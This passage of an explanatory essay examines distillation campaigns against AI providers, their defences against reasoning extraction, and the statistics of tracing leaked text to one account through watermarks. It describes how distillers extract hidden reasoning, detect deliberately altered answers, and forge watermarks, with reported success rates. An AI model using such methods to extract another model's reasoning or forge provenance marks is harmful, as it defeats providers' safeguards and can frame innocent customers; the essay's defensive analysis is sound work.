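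The second argument is true but doesn't address much of the complaint, which is also about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. The first is harder to dismiss while the accusers keep their evidence private. Some of the researchers in Shen's article also pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. These don't refute the accusation, since a model can contain real innovations and still have learned from Claude, but they are evidence that distillation doesn't explain everything K3 can do.

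Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Most people accept distillation by academics, and Toner (2026) drew the line for them at building a commercial competitor. An academic group and a competitor might send very similar prompts. To tell them apart, a provider has to know who they are and how they plan to use the answers, which it can't determine from the traffic alone.

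The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies, and in its February post it used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. That is a reason to want someone else to check the account records, though it doesn't make them wrong. Several accusers have named the same companies, especially Moonshot, which would be strong support if each had reached its conclusion independently. If the agencies relied mainly on what Anthropic and OpenAI told them, the advisory adds much less support than it seems to.

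### Altered answers and shared information

The agencies ask American providers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large business. They also ask providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data, and to compare what they see with other providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

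Altered answers could also help with tracing, although the agencies recommend them for a different reason. If only one group of suspected accounts received a particular alteration, it would serve the same purpose as a watermark key reserved for that group.

The agencies themselves report that distillers check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. An operator with accounts at several providers could compare their answers and discard the ones that look wrong. If the provider suspects the wrong account, it gives an honest customer worse answers without telling them. The provider can hardly avoid this when a reseller mixes many customers' requests, because the distiller and the honest customers share the same accounts.

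Sharing information is less controversial. An operator who splits a campaign among four providers may look fairly small to each, and a provider that bans an account would like to know whether the same payment card is in use elsewhere. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness.

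Providers have also made the most valuable text harder to get. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure is based on the number of "reasoning tokens" that distillers extracted. It therefore covers only the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, and distillers may have collected as much of the answers as before.

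Protecting a model's full reasoning is worthwhile because it reduces the benefit of distillation, although distillers can still gain from summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of two kinds of training data from Claude Opus 4.8. Student models trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, while those trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8 per cent.

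Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began, and has put a filter on its main models that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It says the filter blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest customers are sometimes charged for requests blocked by mistake. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic.

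The 90 to 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of how much distillers took before and after. Any operator that Anthropic never noticed would be missing from both numbers. Some distillers may also have moved to other companies' models, which Anthropic expects if its competitors don't adopt similar defences. Uren had already argued in July that the United States would not beat what he called the "distillation ecosystem".

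OpenAI published its own results on 20 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these attacks in its own tests, so the figures cover the methods it knew about. They don't measure how much text real distillers were still collecting, or through how many accounts.

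## Calculating the odds for one account among a million

Suppose a provider gives each of its million accounts a separate watermark key, then tests a rival's model for every key. Only account 417's key tests positive. No published experiment has tried this with a language model, so the example is hypothetical, as are any numbers given without a source. The example shows how strong the test would have to be before the provider could blame the account.

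### 24,000 accounts with the same text

The 2009 guilt score fails even in an easier case, where the provider has recovered the leaked text itself. Suppose 100,000 leaked items all went to the same 24,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic reported in February. Set the guess probability p to 0, so that every item must have come from one of these accounts. Each account then has a 1 in 24,000 chance of having supplied any given item, and its score is

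1 − (1 − 1/24,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.98

Every account gets this score. The scores add up to about 23,600 expected guilty accounts, although one account could have supplied everything. If exactly one did, each account's probability of guilt should be 1/24,000, or about 0.00004.

The formula treats each item as a separate random draw in which every account has a 1 in 24,000 chance of being picked as the source. After 100,000 draws, nearly every account has been picked at least once, so the score mostly reflects the size of the leak. With 10,000 items every account would score 0.34, and with a million items every account would score almost 1. Even an account that had received only half of the 100,000 items, and so could not have supplied them all, would score 0.88.

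### The probability after a single match

A better calculation compares the possible explanations for the whole set of test results. It needs four quantities:

- n is the number of accounts.
- q is the probability, before any test, that the source lies outside the accounts. The rival may have used published answers, for example, or no text from the provider at all.
- β is the detection power, the probability that the test for an account's mark comes out positive if that account was the source.
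- α is the false-match rate for an account that was not the source.

Assume that at most one account was the source, that all accounts are equally suspect beforehand, and that the tests err independently. There are three ways in which account 417 could be the only match:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability that only account 417 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Account 417 was the source | (1 − q)/n | β(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ |
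| Another account was the source, and its test missed it | (1 − q)(n − 1)/n | (1 − β)α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻² |
| No account was the source | q | α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ |

Multiplying across each row gives the weight of that explanation, and the probability for account 417 is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The powers of 1 − α almost cancel because α is tiny, and n − 1 is practically n. Multiplying top and bottom by n then gives

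P(account 417 was the source) ≈ (1 − q)β / [(1 − q)β + nα((1 − q)(1 − β) + q)]

The product nα is the number of false matches the provider should expect from a search of all its accounts. With q = 0.5 and a detection power of 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + nα). For a million accounts, the probability is 0.5 at a false-match rate of one in a million and 0.999 at one in a billion.

| q | β | α = 10⁻⁶ | α = 10⁻⁷ | α = 10⁻⁹ |
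|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.744 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.526 | 0.991 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.320 | 0.979 |

The 0.45 is the share of students that Chang and colleagues detected when the watermark depended on three preceding tokens. They measured it at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, so the power at one in a billion would be lower. A weak test also makes a negative result less informative. With q = 0.5 and β = 0.45, finding no match would lower the probability that some account was the source only from 0.50 to about 0.35.

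### Does searching every account weaken the match?

Forensic statisticians have argued for more than twenty years about a similar problem. Police sometimes have a DNA profile from a crime scene but no suspect, so they search a database and investigate whoever matches. According to Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Stockmarr argued that searching a database makes a coincidental match more likely, and Balding replied that the likelihood ratio has the same weight no matter how the police found the suspect. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) reports that most Bayesian statisticians think the search even strengthens the case against the suspect, because it rules out everyone else in the database.

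The invented case supports the Bayesian side. Suppose the provider tests only account 417, which has a prior probability of 1 in 2 million of being the source. The test always detects the true source and falsely matches one innocent account in a million. If account 417 matches, the probability that it is the source rises to one third. If the provider then tests the other 999,999 accounts and none match, the probability rises to one half, because only an outside source remains as an alternative.

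After a positive test, an account that investigators already suspected is usually more likely to be the source, because of the evidence that made them suspect it. If payment records had already given account 417 a 1 in 10 chance of being the source, the same positive test would raise the probability to 0.99999.

Stockmarr's concern still matters for how often a provider will make false accusations. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) corrects for a search among M users by replacing the smallest p-value, p, with 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. For a million users and a p-value of one in a million, the result is 0.63, so a search with no guilty account would produce at least one match this strong 63 per cent of the time.

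In the invented case, the probability that account 417 is innocent given its match is one half. Telling a judge that it is one in a million would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses this probability with the probability that an innocent account would match. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the match because a million innocent accounts would produce about one anyway, since the match raised the probability that account 417 is guilty from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2.

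*Forensic identification* (2012) separates the question of whether the culprit is anywhere in the database from the question of whether the culprit is the person who matched. People often confuse the two after a database search. With q = 0.5, β = 0.45 and α at one in a million, the probability that some account was the source is 0.5, but the probability that it was account 417 is only 0.225. The provider might have good reason to believe that some customer was responsible and still suspect the wrong one.

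Pollanen attributes much of the dispute to a difference of scale. In a typical DNA search, coincidental matches are so rare that enlarging the database hardly matters. But a provider that tested a million accounts at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would get about 1,000 innocent matches. Even if the provider knew that the true source was among the matches, each matching account would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the source.

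### Measuring a rate of one in a billion

The difference between 0.5 and 0.999 depends on a false-match rate that is very hard to check. If a tester runs N independent trials on innocent material and sees no false match, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion this way takes about three billion trials.

Providers can calculate the false-match rate instead, but the calculation may rest on a false assumption. Fernandez and colleagues found that earlier work had checked false-match rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. They ran a million tests, using 100,000 Wikipedia passages and ten keys, and got far more false matches than the standard formula predicted. One unmarked entry about an insect genus had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because its formatting repeated the same few tokens many times and the formula counted each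 repetition as new evidence.

They replaced the formula with an exact one and scored each combination of context and token only once. The measured rates then closely matched the predicted rates, except for a watermark that ignored the preceding tokens. A provider can therefore calculate very small rates for text with some confidence.

A stricter threshold misses more guilty accounts. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with watermarked texts averaging 149 tokens, and extrapolated to larger numbers of users. They limited the false-match rate for the whole search to one in a million. With a green-list watermark, they identified the right user for 64 per cent of texts among 100 users and 55 per cent among 10,000. A leaked data set would contain much more text than one of these samples, so the provider could set a strict threshold with less risk of missing the guilty account.

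Without such a correction, false detections can rise with the number of keys, as Fu and Russell (2025) show in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*. They used the best score among all user keys to decide whether a text was watermarked at all, and the share of unmarked texts they wrongly flagged rose from 17.8 per cent with 20 keys to 29.5 per cent with 2,000. They had not set their thresholds for very low error rates, so the increase matters more than the level. When they reserved some tokens for a mark common to all users and required that mark as well, the rate no longer rose with the number of keys.

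Student models are much harder to calibrate, because a test that ranks keys needs a billion keys to certify a false-positive rate of one in a billion. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 keys, which took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a million keys would take 450,000 hours, which a large provider could manage, but a billion would take 450 million hours.

The provider could use the million accounts' own keys as decoys for each other, but one of them always ranks first, so the provider can't tell from first place whether any account was the source. With q = 0.5, ranking first can never raise the probability for account 417 above 0.5. The provider would need extra decoys to raise it further.

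Ranking also guarantees the false-match rate only on average over all keys. Chang and colleagues checked each of their 1,000 keys against 129 sets of answers from unmarked models. At a nominal rate of 5 per cent, the median key gave a false match 4.3 per cent of the time, but the worst did so 23 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the watermark's context length. Chance alone would rarely push the worst of 1,000 keys above 13.5 per cent.

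Customers with bad keys would receive most of the false accusations. If account 417's false-match rate is 1 in 10,000, its probability of being the source after a single match is about 1 per cent, however good the other keys are. Checking one key thoroughly is also hard. Even if the 129 sets of answers were independent and produced no false match, they could only show that the key's false-match rate was below about 2.3 per cent.

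### Tests that fail together

A provider that can't measure a false-match rate of one in a billion might try to reach it by combining tests. Three tests with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 each would give one in a billion if their errors were independent. But suppose that for 1 account in 100,000, all three tests give a false match for the same reason, such as the suspect model happening to favour the same phrases as that account's key. The combined rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, and the probability for account 417 falls from 0.999 to about 0.09.

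The same problem arises when a provider combines many weak clues, such as login times, network addresses and prompt topics. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person would match 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 10⁻³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Links between people, such as attendance at the same event, can make false alerts even more likely.

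A provider searching its logs for "suspicious" accounts has much the same problem unless it decides beforehand which clues count. It should also test the whole procedure on accounts it knows to be innocent, because multiplying the separate error rates ignores any cause the errors share.

### Many accounts under one operator

The formula assumes that only one account is guilty. If accounts 417 and 902 both matched at a false-match rate of one in a billion, the formula would give each a probability of guilt of almost 0.5. But the chance of even one false match among a million innocent accounts is only about 1 in 1,000, so it's more likely that both accounts supplied text, perhaps for the same operator.

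With thousands of accounts, the more likely outcome is no match, because each account's mark is too diluted to detect. Codes designed against collusion don't solve this because they would need too many positions. If 24,000 accounts combine their text, Tardos's original code needs 100 × 24,000² × 21, or about 1.2 × 10¹², positions to keep the chance of accusing a given innocent account at one in a billion. The later version by Skoric and colleagues needs about a tenth of that for similar protection.

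The upper estimate for an average account in the February campaigns is 17 million tokens. Even if every token could carry one position, such an account would receive only about 1 in 7,000 of the positions in the shorter code. The scheme by Cohen and colleagues has the same problem. Even with enough text, these schemes are guaranteed to identify only one colluder, which would leave the operator with 23,999 accounts.

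The provider would do better to use one key for each suspected group of accounts. Suppose it has 50 such groups and a 0.5 probability that one of them was the source. If the false-match rate is 1 in 1,000, the detection power is 0.45, and exactly one group matches, the probability that this group was the source is 0.85. But the result depends on the grouping, and an honest customer whom the provider put in the wrong group would share the blame.

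### Honest customers and stolen passwords

So far the calculation covers only whether the text came through account 417, not whether its holder passed it on.

Suppose that 20 of the million accounts secretly supply text to competitors, 200 belong to customers who publish large collections of answers in good faith, and 30 are controlled by someone who stole the password. Suppose also that each of these 250 accounts is equally likely to have supplied the rival's training data. Even if the provider were certain that the text came through account 417, the chance that the account's holder had secretly supplied it would be only 8 per cent.

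A lower false-match rate wouldn't change that 8 per cent, so the provider would need other evidence. It could search the web for the answers, or check whether the account's logins suddenly moved to another country. Innocent publication would be less likely if the matching text included prompts that the customer never published.

Current tracing systems leave this work to the investigator. Karim and colleagues, for example, exclude credential sharing from the scope of their method, which identifies only the registered recipient of a copy.

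### Forged marks

A false match can also be deliberate, because outsiders can forge a provider's watermark in text that the provider's model did not write. In the strongest attack tested in *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), detectors accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the forged texts as genuine, and 47 to 64 per cent of the attempts also met the benchmark's standard for text quality.

*DITTO* (2025) describes forgery by a model that has learned the watermark from a victim's text. Inheriting the watermark lets the owner recognise a student model, but it also lets the student produce text that a detector attributes to the owner. A forger could make the mark considerably stronger without a noticeable loss of quality, so poor writing would not necessarily reveal the forgery.

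*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against forged watermarks. The provider picks one of several secret watermark keys at random for each answer and accepts a text as genuine only if it matches exactly one key. A forger who learns from many answers tends to pick up several keys, so a text that matches two or more reveals the forgery. Up to 87 per cent of attempts to forge harmful text succeeded with one key, and as few as 1 per cent with four.

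Their mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. With four keys, it allows the forger a success rate of up to 42 per cent. It also assumes that the forger can't tell which answers used which key and that the keys' test results are independent. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established this independence.

The defence would also be hard to adapt to student models. A student trained on one customer's answers would presumably inherit traces of all four keys, so the rule for detecting forged text could reject a genuine match. The provider would have to judge the whole pattern of keys instead.

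These studies concern forging a provider's mark. Framing one customer is a more specific task, for which a forger would need enough text with that customer's mark to imitate it. The most exposed customers are probably businesses that build public products on the API, because anyone can collect those products' answers. Karim and colleagues recognise a similar danger for marks in weights. Since an attacker can copy the public marks in their system, they trace leaks with separate marks that stay secret.

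The possibility of forgery limits how strongly a match can implicate an account, even when the false-match rate is very low. Suppose that, if the true source isn't one of the accounts, there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone has planted a randomly chosen customer's mark in the model. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, the probability that account 417 is the source falls from 0.999 to about 0.91. A stricter threshold can't raise it much, because a good forgery would pass that too. If the forger had a reason to choose account 417 in particular, such as a commercial dispute with its holder, the probability would be lower still.

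### What the provider can do with the result

The probability the provider needs depends on what it plans to do. A private review of account 417's logs costs little and doesn't have to harm the customer, so it would be reasonable at a probability of 1 per cent, which is 20,000 times the account's prior probability of 1 in 2 million. The provider might also find evidence about logins and payments, which the watermark can't provide.

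Suspending an account requires stronger evidence because a mistake could shut down an honest business. If wrongly suspending an account is four times as harmful as leaving the real source active, the provider should suspend only above a probability of 0.8. But the provider doesn't always need to know whether the holder is guilty. If a thief controls the account, locking it protects the holder too. If the holder published the answers in good faith, suspension achieves almost nothing, since the text is already public. If the provider is unsure, it could first limit the account's traffic and ask the customer for an explanation.

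The holder's own conduct matters much more for a contract claim. Civil courts in common-law countries generally require a claimant to show that its case is more likely true than not. A 0.999 probability that the text came through the account would not meet that standard if there were only an 8 per cent chance that the holder had secretly supplied it. The provider would have less to prove about the holder's intentions if the contract made the holder responsible for everything done through the account, or forbade publishing answers for use as training data.

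The customer's lawyers would also ask how the provider measured a rate of one in a billion. With perfect detection power, a match is a billion times more probable if account 417 supplied the text than by chance. An expert who reported only that ratio would mislead the court, because a match is just as probable if the account holder published the text and the rival copied it.

A public accusation needs the strongest case, because a later correction may not repair the damage to the customer's reputation. Outsiders also can't check the match, because the provider must keep its keys secret to prevent forgery. The provider could let an independent examiner run the test and review the calibration, but the examiner would still be judging a mark that the provider had assigned. Before naming anyone, the provider should have evidence that doesn't depend on the mark, such as payments from the rival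 to the account's holder.

Karim and colleagues limit the chance of a false accusation to 1 in 1,000 per investigation. With a million accounts, that requires a false-match rate of about one in a billion per account. A provider that ran 1,000 such investigations a year could still expect to name an innocent customer about once a year.
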